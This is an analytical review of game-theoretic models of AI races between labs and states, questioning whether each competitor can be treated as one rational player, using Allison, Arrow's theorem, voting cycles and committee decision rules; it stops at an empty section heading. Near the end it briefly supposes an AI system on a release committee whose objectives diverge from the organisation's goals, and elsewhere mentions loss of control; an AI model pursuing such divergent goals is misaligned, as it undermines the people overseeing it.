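# Unitary rational actor assumptions in models of AI competition

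## How race models treat a lab or a state as one player

A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose how fast or how safely to develop a technology, and the first to succeed gains most. Economists have long used such models to study commercial research, and international relations scholars have used similar ones to study arms races. Since the early 2010s, researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence. The competitors are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or countries, usually the United States and China. Nearly every version treats each competitor as a unitary actor, which is a group modeled as one decision-maker with one set of preferences. Most versions also assume that this actor is rational, meaning that its preferences are consistent and it picks the option that best satisfies them, given its beliefs.

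An actor can be unitary without being rational, as when a dictator makes every decision but keeps changing his mind. Rational individuals also don't always form a unitary actor, since a parliament made up entirely of them may never settle on a policy.

Labs and states are made up of people who want different things. In a company, the board, the chief executive, the investors and the staff all have some influence over how fast the work goes. A government has ministries and a legislature, and an election or a succession may replace its leaders before the race is over. Treating a lab or a state as one player may be a harmless simplification or may produce a wrong answer, depending on whether the modeller wants to predict the speed of development, the care that developers take, or the chance that rivals agree to slow down.

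### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Most later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

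A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, so a high maximum µ describes a technology where skill decides the race and skipping them helps little.

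Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this is close to the real situation, since developers know their budgets but not how hard the problem is. Suppose every team has safety level s and one team lowers its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster, so its expected payoff also falls by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that value is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − µ/(en) when teams choose less than full safety.

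With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the risk rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity in the two-team race reduces the risk to zero.

In the model, more information raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When the two teams with enmity 1 each learn their own capability, the risk rises from one half to two thirds. The effect is clearer when skill matters more. At µ = 2, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any capabilities, one third when each team knows only its own, and about 42 per cent when every team knows them all. In that last case, the leading team takes care in proportion to its lead, so it is least careful when the second team is close behind. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a good deal. Then only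 weak teams take risks, and the winner of a crowded race is seldom weak.

This leads to two practical recommendations, to build trust between teams and to encourage them to merge. The second assumes that a merged team acts as a single player, because otherwise the merger doesn't remove a competitor from the race. Two labs that merge on paper but keep fighting over computers and credit may still be competing with each other.

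*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the same game with firms in place of teams, and a RAND report on rivalry between countries describes the game as a study of countries' choices. The algebra is identical each time, although a start-up and a nuclear power make decisions differently.

### Four claims in one assumption

Assigning a single s and a single e to a lab or a state involves four assumptions about it.

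One assumption behind treating a lab or a state as one player is that its members share a set of preferences. In the two-team example, the predicted chance of disaster is 50% if people with enmity 1 set policy in both teams, and zero if people with enmity 1/2 do. A founder who cannot bear to lose and a safety researcher who does not mind who wins may well work at the same lab, so the modeller has to choose whose enmity to use. Taking the average means guessing how much influence each has over policy. The conflict among OpenAI's board, investors and chief executive since 2023 casts doubt on the assumption, as do the AI company employees' request in 2026 for a brake on development and the dispute inside the US government over whether Nvidia, the chip designer, may sell its products to China.

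The model also has each team make one decision. In practice, different bodies make the many choices about budgets, staffing, tests and release dates that together determine a safety level. Even a single committee can make inconsistent choices by majority vote when each member's preferences are consistent. In China, ministries, local governments and companies have pursued conflicting aims over American chips, and it is hard to identify when the country as a whole made a decision.

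Another assumption is faithful execution, meaning that the s a team chooses is the s its AI ends up with. Economists discuss failures of this kind in terms of a principal, such as an owner or a president, who hands over a decision, and an agent, such as a manager or a department, who makes it or carries it out. Agents have their own aims and often know more than the people who appointed them. The obvious case is a lab owner who hires a manager to run the race, though the owner might want a manager more aggressive than himself.

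Finally, the preferences have to stay the same over time. This assumption is implicit in the 2013 model, which has no time periods, so the team that chooses s is by construction the team that later benefits or suffers from the result. But US policy on AI safety has changed with the president. Anthropic combines a trust meant to protect its safety mission with a stock market listing that brings in new owners. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to halt superintelligence would have to outlast the leaders who signed it.

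A group can fail one of these tests and pass the others. A company under a domineering founder, for example, may have one will, reach one decision and have staff who carry it out, but only until the founder leaves.

### Recent models with two players

One of the plainest uses of the assumption is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in December 2025 by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.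 If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with a lower probability, x.

Accelerating against a rival who holds back therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected reward. If this amount is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country's choice depends largely on what it expects the other to do.

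Abraham and colleagues leave out the tactics of firms and write that "we assume that countries guide these choices". In their basic model, a country sets its priorities and its companies follow. The limitations they list include that private firms are not players and that government decisions are more complicated than payoffs suggest.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, so that accelerating alone is worth 2, and let the shared cost c be 3. Restraint is stable because the cost exceeds the gain. Now suppose that the people who set the pace in one of the two countries value coming first just as highly but bear only half of the shared cost, because most of the damage would fall on others. They compare a gain of 2 with a cost of 1.5, and they accelerate. The other country's leaders bear the whole cost, but they accelerate too, because the cost will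 now be incurred either way and holding back would only lower their country's odds of coming first. The division within one country has made mutual restraint unstable, even though no one's estimate of the danger has changed.

The same RAND report has a version with repeated rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns of C each if both keep to the baseline pace or D each if both accelerate. They can sustain restraint with a grim trigger strategy, under which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The threat of permanent acceleration is enough when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and C is larger than D. But the threat covers every later round, and a country with elections cannot promise who will be governing then or whether that government will be willing to carry it out.

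A second RAND paper, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also has the United States and China as its players. Root begins with a one-shot game in which cooperation would bring the most growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. He then adds destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes things worse. Last, he adds cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation. The stakes and timing change between versions, but each country remains a single actor throughout.

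Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, adopt the assumption for a different reason. They want to refute, on its supporters' own terms, the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. So they explicitly assume, without arguing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and above all concerned to survive. Under these assumptions, a race invites a preemptive attack by the rival, raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and concentrates overwhelming power in a few hands at home. Each state should then prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. A treaty would not need perfect verification,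 because each side needs only enough confidence that the other is complying.

The argument works well as a reply to people who already think of states this way, but it is weak on the danger at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that the one company, project leader or part of the security establishment in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. That advantage would be a loss for the country, but it might be the main attraction for the project leader. The argument infers that the state will prefer to abstain because a superintelligence would wreck its internal order. This follows only if the people who decide have the state's preferences, and this is the case in which they have the most reason not to.

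Models of firms also treat each firm as one player. In September 2026, several chief executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that could happen without government intervention, but they model each executive as a profit-maximising firm. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and both risk a common disaster whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, both racing and restraint are possible in a middle range, and restraint is the only equilibrium when the danger is high. A lower discount rate, which means more patience about future profits, favours restraint. Each firm has a single, constant discount rate, so the model leaves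 out differences in patience within a firm, such as those between a founder who thinks in decades and a shareholder who can sell tomorrow. Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Treating a lab or a state as one player does not by itself make a model pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rational players race however large the catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in a state's own interest, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. All three papers reason about single players but disagree about what those players stand to gain and lose, which is one more reason to ask whose gains and losses the payoff table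 includes.

### Why modellers keep the assumption

Race models treat a lab or a state as one player mostly because it simplifies the analysis. Two countries with two options each produce four outcomes to compare. If each country is instead modeled as three officials with two options each, there are 64 combinations, and the modeler must still specify how the officials' choices add up to a policy. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, give this as the main motive in the study of international relations, where scholars have limited effort and want to devote it to how nations deal with each other. Even Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the best-known attack on the assumption, concedes that it is a "productive shorthand".

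A modeller can also defend the assumption in principle, by claiming only that a government behaves as if it had one mind. Allison quotes Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, who claimed that a rational outline brings out "astounding continuity in foreign policy" whatever the motives of successive statesmen. If Morgenthau is right, the claim about stable preferences holds, at least for great powers and their oldest concerns. But Allison points out that analysts who use this method reason backwards from what a nation did to a goal that the action would have served. Almost any behaviour can be explained this way, because the goal is left open until afterwards. A race model is less vulnerable to this objection because it fixes the payoffs beforehand and could turn out wrong, but the modeller has usually picked those payoffs too.

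Another defence is that pressure makes labs and states act as one. An indecisive firm loses staff, customers and funding to a decisive one, and a state in danger puts its quarrels aside. One member of the committee that advised President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis recalled that protocol mattered little "when the nation's life was at stake". This is partly right, but pressure produces unity only on what the rivals are competing over. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the team with the highest score wins, so slowness is a disadvantage. A team bitterly divided about safety can still win, so long as the faster faction keeps winning the argument. Competition could make labs look unitary about speed while their safety level still depends on who won the last internal fight.

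The remaining defence of the unitary assumption is that some leaders can impose a decision on their subordinates. A US president appoints the top officials of the executive branch and can dismiss them, so Bendor and Hammond ask why he would need to bargain with them. In their view, he must do so mainly when most outside political actors oppose him and he lacks the support to counter them, because officials can then turn to allies in Congress. Officials also have influence because they know which problems exist, which options are workable and what happened to the last order, though an attentive president can learn much of this himself. Bendor and Hammond cite a test of several models of how presidents and subordinates interact, which found that bureaucratic politics thrived largely when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. If so, the unitary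 assumption should be most accurate for the few AI decisions that reach top leaders and stay with them, and least accurate for testing rules, licences and inspections, which determine much of the actual level of safety.

### Allison's three models of government action

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and the Soviets removed the missiles. The political scientist Graham Allison explained these events in three different ways in a 1968 paper and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

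He illustrates the difference with a chess game. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is making them to win. After several games, the observer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Or there might be several players with separate aims who share control of the pieces and bargain over every move. Moving a rook might then lose a knight for no gain to its side, but make the rook chief guardian of the palace.

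The single chess player corresponds to the rational actor model. The nation has "one set of specified goals", one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences, and it chooses the best option. On this account, Kennedy's advisers weighed six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. They chose the blockade because it was firm without being an attack, left the next move to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and risked a clash only at sea near Florida, where the US Navy was far stronger.

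Under the organizational process model, government action is the output of large organisations following standard procedures. Leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what these organisations do. On this view, the Soviet missile sites in Cuba may have had their characteristic layout because the units always built missile sites that way, not for any strategic reason. Under the governmental politics model, government action results from bargaining among leaders who hold different posts and want different things, and it may be something none of them intended.

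Suppose a lab releases an AI system after little safety testing. A rational actor explanation is that the lab judged the extra speed worth the extra risk. An organizational explanation is that the testing team reused its checks from the previous system, which didn't suit the new one. A political explanation is that the head of product got an early launch date and the head of safety got a bigger budget for next year. Only the first explanation fits what Armstrong and colleagues mean by choosing s. Raising the penalty for a disaster, the natural remedy in a race model, might do little in the other two cases.

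### Bendor and Hammond's objections

Allison's work persuaded many readers that the unitary rational actor model failed to explain the Cuban missile crisis. Bendor and Hammond think he tested a weak version of the model. Allison's rational actor usually has a single goal, decides once, faces no uncertainty and takes little account of how an opponent will respond. Rational choice theory requires none of these restrictions. A rational state can want both to defend Cuba and to correct the nuclear balance, weigh this year against the next decade, and be unsure of its rival's goals. Most importantly, it can base its choices on what it expects its rival to do, as in game theory. Allison never mentions Nash equilibrium, although the outcome of the crisis depended on what both governments did.

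One of their examples shows how a perfectly united government can look erratic. The United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or refrain. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer to refrain, but if the Soviets refrain, the Americans prefer to inspect casually and save themselves the trouble. If the Americans inspect casually, the Soviets prefer to install missiles, and if the Soviets install them, the Americans prefer to inspect closely. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side chooses at random to keep the other guessing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two coherent players can also reach a result that both dislike. Neither erratic AI policy nor a race that everyone deplores is therefore evidence, by itself, that the players are divided.

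They also find the two rival models loosely specified. They sort theories of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several decision-makers share goals, and whether decision-makers are fully rational and fully informed. Allison presumably meant the organizational process model and the governmental politics model to be distinct, but both can fall into the same category, with several imperfectly rational people who have conflicting goals and incomplete information. It is then unclear which assumption produces which prediction. The political model also includes so many factors, down to personality and personal debts, that they call it an "analytical kitchen sink". Allison revised the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but the historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition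 left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

People who disagree may have the same goals but different beliefs. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers all wanted the missiles gone without a war, and their arguments could have come from honest disagreement about what an air strike would lead to. People who share goals try to persuade each other, and new evidence can end the dispute. If they want different things, evidence will not help much, and they have to bargain or outvote someone. A dispute within an AI lab over whether a system is dangerous could be of either kind, and the two kinds call for different models.

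Dividing an organisation can also strengthen it. The US Navy set several teams to work independently on a key component of its Polaris missile. If each of three teams has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 per cent. In a race model, this internal division raises the player's capability c, apart from any effect it has on s.

Bendor and Hammond would have preferred the political model with far fewer parts, perhaps only the domestic political environment and the hierarchy inside the executive branch. It is fair to ask for similar simplicity from anyone who splits a player in an AI race, and to ask them to name the members, say whether the members differ over goals or over facts, and give the rule that combines their choices into one speed and one safety level.

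## A divided release committee: when a group can be modelled as one player

In a hypothetical lab, a committee of two decides what happens to each new model. One member comes from the commercial side and the other from the safety team. When they set the pace for the next model, a senior researcher joins them, and the three can choose to race, slow down or pause. The commercial member ranks the options race, slow down, pause. The safety member ranks them slow down, pause, race, because a slower lab can test more and still stay near the frontier. The researcher thinks slowing down gives away the lead with little gain in safety, and ranks them pause, race, slow down.

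### Votes that run in a circle

The committee votes on two options at a time, and the majority wins. Race beats slow because the commercial member and the researcher prefer it. Slow beats pause because the commercial member and the safety member prefer it. But pause beats race because the safety member and the researcher prefer it. The majority therefore prefers race to slow, slow to pause, and pause to race, so the committee has no consistent ranking even though each member has a sensible one.

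A race model can't treat such a committee as a player. The model needs a utility function, which gives higher numbers to options the player likes better. This committee prefers race to slow, slow to pause, and pause to race, so the number for race would have to be higher than itself. Rationality is otherwise a weak requirement. *Rational Choice Agency and Structure* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that a utility-maximising model has to assume only that people "Have Preferences that Won't Cycle". This committee doesn't meet that standard, although a selfish or badly informed player can.

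Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. A chair who wants to race puts slow against pause, and then puts the winner, slow, against race. A chair who wants a pause starts with race against slow, so that pause meets race in the final. Members can respond by voting strategically. If slow meets pause first, the safety member can see that slow would lose to race, and can vote for pause instead, which then wins the final. But a chair who expects this can still get race by putting race against pause first and leaving slow for the final. Two labs with identical staff could therefore make different choices, one racing and the other pausing, depending on who chairs the meeting.

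Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it sets four conditions:

- The rule gives a consistent group ranking whatever the members' rankings happen to be.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
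- No single member's preferences always decide the matter.

No rule meets all four. Majority voting meets the last three and fails the first, as the committee found out.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out modelling a particular lab as one player. A rule that fails for some combinations of rankings may still work for the rankings held by the people at that lab. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to a committee that takes account of how strongly its members feel. And a lab with a domineering founder gets consistent preferences by breaking the condition against dictators. That might be bad governance, but a modeller who only wants to predict what the lab will do can still treat it as one player.

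### How the circle can disappear

Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and every member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Pause, slow and race look like points on such a line, but the researcher breaks the pattern by preferring both ends to the middle. If the researcher instead ranked pause first, slow second and race third, slow would beat each of the other options, and the committee would behave like its middle member. Similarly, Hug (1999) argues in *Nonunitary Actors in Spatial Models* that models of international relations which represent policies as points in space are safe if policy has only one dimension or if the actors really are unitary.

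In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's only choice is its safety level, so a committee that argues only about that level could well act as one player. It may no longer do so if members trade safety off against something else, such as who gets access to the AI model or how much computing power to buy, because members then can't be placed on a single line.

A veto can also stop a group's majority choices from going in a circle. In *The War Trap* (1981), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used Arrow's reasoning to justify treating a state as one person. He argued that if agendas are open to manipulation, a state acts with a purpose only when there is consensus or one decision-maker. He therefore assumed a dominant leader whose approval is necessary for war. In *Advice and Consent* (1992), Haney, Herzberg and Wilson found this too strong, since a leader who can reject advice may still be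 constrained by the advisers who supply it. They model a leader who can accept or refuse what a coalition of advisers proposes. With such a veto, there is always at least one policy that no other proposal can defeat. In one of their examples, three advisers have no stable majority choice, but adding the leader creates a line of stable policies, from the leader's favourite to a compromise some distance away. The order of proposals determines where on that line the group ends up.

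The imagined committee shows that a veto may achieve little. Suppose the lab is already racing, and any change of pace needs a majority that includes the safety member. If members consider only the next vote, the safety member and the researcher vote to pause. Then the safety member and the commercial member vote to move from pause to slow, and the committee stays there. Slow is the researcher's least favourite option, so a researcher who foresees the second vote will refuse to leave race, and the lab will keep racing despite the safety member's veto. If every change needed all three votes, the committee would never move, since each option is somebody's favourite.

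### Achen's unitary state

In his 1988 paper *A State with Bureaucratic Politics Is Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor*, the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that quarrels among officials do not by themselves prevent a state from having consistent preferences. If he is right, the "as if" defence of race models is supported by more than convenience.

A committee could act as one player if its decisions reflect how strongly its members feel. Suppose each member scores the options from 0 to 10. The commercial member gives race 10, slow 7 and pause 0. The safety member gives slow 10, pause 5 and race 0, and the researcher gives pause 10, race 4 and slow 0. These scores match the rankings that produced the circle. But the totals are 17 for slow, 15 for pause and 14 for race, so if bargaining leads the committee to the option with the highest total, it has a consistent ranking.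 Doubling the researcher's influence raises pause to 25, against 18 for race and 17 for slow. The committee's first choice is then pause instead of slow, but it is still one player with one set of preferences.

The conditions for this kind of representation are demanding. Each member must have consistent preferences, and the bargaining must work as though it were adding up the members' scores. Each member's influence must also stay the same whatever the options are. Uncertain outcomes add another difficulty, because a lab's members may disagree about both goals and facts, two kinds of dispute that Bendor and Hammond separate. If the safety member thinks disaster is likely and the commercial member doesn't, a weighted total of their scores can still rank the options. But that total generally can't be split into one estimate of the danger and one set of goals, and a race model needs both.

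Fixed influence is perhaps the hardest condition to meet in a hierarchy. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) models an agency in which a subordinate sets a policy and a boss can change it, though doing so takes time and effort. Suppose a testing manager wants 12 weeks of tests before release and the boss wants none, but the boss will overrule the manager only to save more than 8 weeks. If the options are 12 weeks and 6, the agency picks 12, because overruling the manager would save only 6 weeks. If the options are 6 weeks and none, it picks 6 for the same reason. If the options are 12 weeks and none, the boss overrules the manager and there are no tests. These choices form a cycle even though nobody votes, and no fixed pair of weights could reproduce them.

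Jo's agency is still predictable, but no single set of preferences will do, so the modeller has to describe two people and what the boss would lose by overruling the manager. If the manager can propose any number of weeks, the tests will last 8, the most the boss will tolerate. As long as the manager wants more than 8 weeks, only a change in the boss's views affects the result. If the manager wanted only 5, the tests would last 5 weeks, and small changes in the boss's views would have no effect. A new chief executive might therefore change a lab's safety policy a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how far apart the two levels of management already were.

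### From two members to one utility function

Marketing researchers have described a family choosing a holiday by a weighted average of its members' preferences, sometimes giving the parents more weight. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, object that it is unclear which decision rule, if any, corresponds to such an average. They instead start from the decision rule and work out what preferences it gives the group.

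They concentrate on two aggregation rules, which combine members' judgments into one decision. Unanimity requires every member to approve a project, while polyarchy requires only one. Suppose the researcher in the imagined lab is away and the two remaining members decide on a release. Let x be how well the release turns out, with negative numbers for harm. The commercial member has utility 5 + x and the safety member has utility −5 + 3x, the two functions in Csaszar and Eklund's main example. Both members want a higher x, but the commercial member starts out in favour of most releases, while the safety member starts out against them and cares three times as much about the result.

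The first step is to convert each member's utility into a chance of approval. People misjudge projects, so Csaszar and Eklund add a random error to each member's utility, and the member approves if the sum is above zero. The errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, chosen so that a member with utility u approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)). For a release with x = 1, the commercial member's utility is 6, so that member has a 99.8 per cent chance of approving. The safety member's utility is −2, and the chance is 11.9 per cent.

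Under unanimity, the two members' chances of approving are multiplied, so the committee approves the release about 11.9 per cent of the time. Under polyarchy, the committee rejects the release only if both members do, so it approves 99.8 per cent of the time.

The last step is to find the utility that would make a single person approve as often as the group does. If s is the group's chance of approval, this utility is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), which is about −2.0 under unanimity and 6.1 under polyarchy. Repeating the calculation for every x gives the group's utility function.

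The exact formulas are untidy, but under unanimity the group's utility is roughly the lowest of three numbers: the commercial member's utility, the safety member's utility and their sum. Under polyarchy, it is roughly the highest of the three. The sum matters because the members' chances of approving a release multiply. When both dislike a release, each is unlikely to approve it, and the chance that both approve it by mistake is far smaller. Under unanimity, the group therefore acts as if it disliked the release more than either member does.

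### The bet of plus or minus 10

Csaszar and Eklund then offer the group a bet that pays 10 or −10 with equal probability. Under unanimity the group's utility is −40 for the loss and 15 for the win, which average −12.5, the same as for a certain loss of 2.5. Under polyarchy the utilities are −5 and 40, which average 17.5, the same as for a certain gain of about 4.4.

Adding the two members makes the comparison more striking, because both have straight-line utility functions and so are indifferent between the bet and a certain outcome of zero.

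| Who decides | Utility of −10 | Utility of +10 | Average | Equivalent certain outcome | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial member alone | −5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| Safety member alone | −35 | 25 | −5 | 0 | 58% |
| Both, by unanimity | −40 | 15 | −12.5 | −2.5 | 73% |
| Both, by polyarchy | −5 | 40 | 17.5 | +4.4 | 11% |

Both members are risk-neutral, but the group is risk-averse or risk-seeking depending on its decision rule. Under unanimity it demands better odds than the safety member would alone, and under polyarchy it accepts worse odds than the commercial member would alone, so no weighted average of the two could reproduce its choices.

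Some of this effect comes from how the calculation treats the bet. Csaszar and Eklund apply the group's utility to each outcome and then take the average. A real committee would more likely vote on the bet itself, with each member averaging over the outcomes first. Without random errors, unanimity would then require a 58 per cent chance of winning, which is the safety member's threshold, and polyarchy would require 25 per cent, which is the commercial member's. Unanimity is still the more cautious rule, but the gap between the rules shrinks from 62 percentage points to 33. The smaller gap is probably the better guide, since a release vote is usually a vote on a gamble.

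The method also assumes that members make independent mistakes. Under this assumption, two members who each have an even chance of approving will both approve only a quarter of the time. But if both rely on the same flawed test report, they may make the same mistake, and a second signature then adds much less protection. Csaszar and Eklund say that a modeller can relax this assumption, but that doing so requires different algebra.

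They also have an answer to Arrow's theorem that no rule can meet every condition for a good one. They only want to describe the rule an organisation actually uses. That seems right, but the method avoids cycles partly because it considers projects one at a time. The committee says yes or no to each release, and every release gets a number. The method does not make the three-member committee consistent when it votes on race against slow, slow against pause, and pause against race.

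### Two firms with divided managements

A modeller can use a group's utility function to put a divided organisation into a model built for single players. Csaszar and Eklund do this with Cournot competition, a standard model in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In their version, the firms don't know how strong demand will be. Each firm is either risk-neutral or made up of the two members from the bet, who decide by unanimity or by polyarchy.

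Output is highest when both firms are polyarchies. Higher output means larger gains if demand is strong and larger losses if it is weak, and a polyarchy gives most weight to the gains. Two firms run by unanimity produce less and earn more, because they don't oversupply the market. Even so, Csaszar and Eklund suggest that competition could push firms towards polyarchy, the riskier structure.

Treating speed in a race like output in a Cournot market suggests that labs where anyone can approve a project will race harder. This comparison is reasonable up to a point, but rivals may react differently in a race. A Cournot firm usually produces less when it expects its rival to produce more, which dampens the effect of one reckless firm. A lab that expects its rival to accelerate may accelerate too. A loose approval rule in one lab could then speed up both, causing more damage than the Cournot result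 suggests.

A cautious decision rule can still produce incautious behaviour. Csaszar and Eklund also model a firm that pays someone else to do the work, and the firm run by unanimity offers the strongest incentives because it is the most averse to low output. A lab committee whose members most fear falling behind could therefore decide by unanimity and still drive its researchers hard. Unanimity magnifies whatever aversions the members have, so it improves safety only if they are averse to accidents.

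### Who can veto a release and who can start one

The bet becomes a release decision if a working AI counts as a gain of 10 and a disaster as a loss of 10. When the two members vote on this gamble, a committee that needs both signatures releases the model only if the chance of disaster is below about 42 per cent. If either member can release the model alone, the threshold is 75 per cent. The members, their goals and the technology are the same in both cases, so a modeller who knows only that the lab contains one keen person and one worried person can't tell which threshold to use.

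The difference between requiring unanimity and requiring only one approval grows with the size of the group. If three members each independently have an even chance of approving, all three approve 12.5 per cent of the time, while at least one approves 87.5 per cent of the time, the same odds as for the Navy's three Polaris teams. The higher chance helps when the organisation needs one good idea, but it is dangerous when one bad decision can cause serious harm. Csaszar and Eklund find that larger groups become more averse to risk under unanimity and more willing to take risks under polyarchy, where one approval is enough.

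A lab can use both rules at different stages. One enthusiastic manager may be enough to start a training run, while a release needs approval from several people. Such a lab would start many risky projects and release few of them. A race model with a single safety level would describe this lab badly, particularly if some of the danger arises during training or internal use, before the release committee meets.

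The effect of a unanimity rule also depends on what happens when members fail to agree. In these examples, the rule favours caution because a project doesn't go ahead without approval. If the release date is already fixed and postponing it requires unanimity, the commercial member can force the release by refusing to postpone, and the safety member's veto can block only a postponement.

So far both members have wanted a higher x, but they may also want opposite things. Suppose x is the amount of public access to the model, and the commercial member wants more while the safety member wants less. Csaszar and Eklund analyse a case with this structure, with utilities of 1 + x and −1 − 0.5x. Under unanimity, only compromises near the middle have much chance of passing, and even the most acceptable one passes only about 20 per cent of the time. Under polyarchy, the extremes are the most likely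 to pass, since each has one strong supporter. The same lab, with the same members and preferences, might therefore look moderate and indecisive under unanimity but erratic under polyarchy.

Csaszar and Eklund suggest extending the method to committees that include an AI system. The system could be a gatekeeper, whose approval is necessary, or a spotter, whose approval is sufficient. They warn that the organisation would have to test what the system is optimising, because its utility function may not match the organisation's goals.

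### Role-play when the equations become unmanageable

The method works best with a few members and a known rule. Four organisations with three members each, and two options per member, already produce 4,096 combinations of choices in a single round, without counting deals, lies or lost elections. Role-play exercises can include these, but they don't produce exact predictions.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants play at least four major governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to develop radically transformative AI. Unlike most race models, the game separates a country's government from its companies. In a structured elicitation led by an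 independent specialist, the game's three senior facilitators described what they had seen over almost 200 hours of play.

Some of these observations support the unitary assumption. Companies usually sided with their own country's government, so the players tended to form two national blocs, one American and one Chinese. But there were divisions over safety within the blocs. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. A model in which the government picks a safety level and its companies carry it out would not have captured this. American companies and leaders also disagreed about autonomous weapons, and resolved the disagreement through deals over policy or resources.

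Elections disrupted long-term American strategy in the games, while China was generally more consistent. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a partnership with companies. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, contrary to the idea of a race with one winner. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military action to stop the other from deploying its system.

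These findings are suggestive but weak evidence about real labs and states. They come from three people's recollections of games they ran, and they don't measure how often each pattern would occur outside the game. A declared purpose of *Intelligence Rising* is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, which may affect both its rules and what facilitators remember. The contrast between the two countries is especially suspect because many players are familiar with American elections but not with bargaining among Chinese ministries, and a player who has never heard of that bargaining will naturally play China as united. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American participants had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

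A more direct test of the unitary assumption would run the same scenario twice, once with one person deciding for each lab and once with a divided committee deciding. Varying the committee's decision rule would also show whether real people reproduce the gap between unanimity and polyarchy. Csaszar and Eklund propose a simpler laboratory experiment that would measure each member's utility function and check whether the group's choices match the prediction.

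## Three labs that hire managers to race for them

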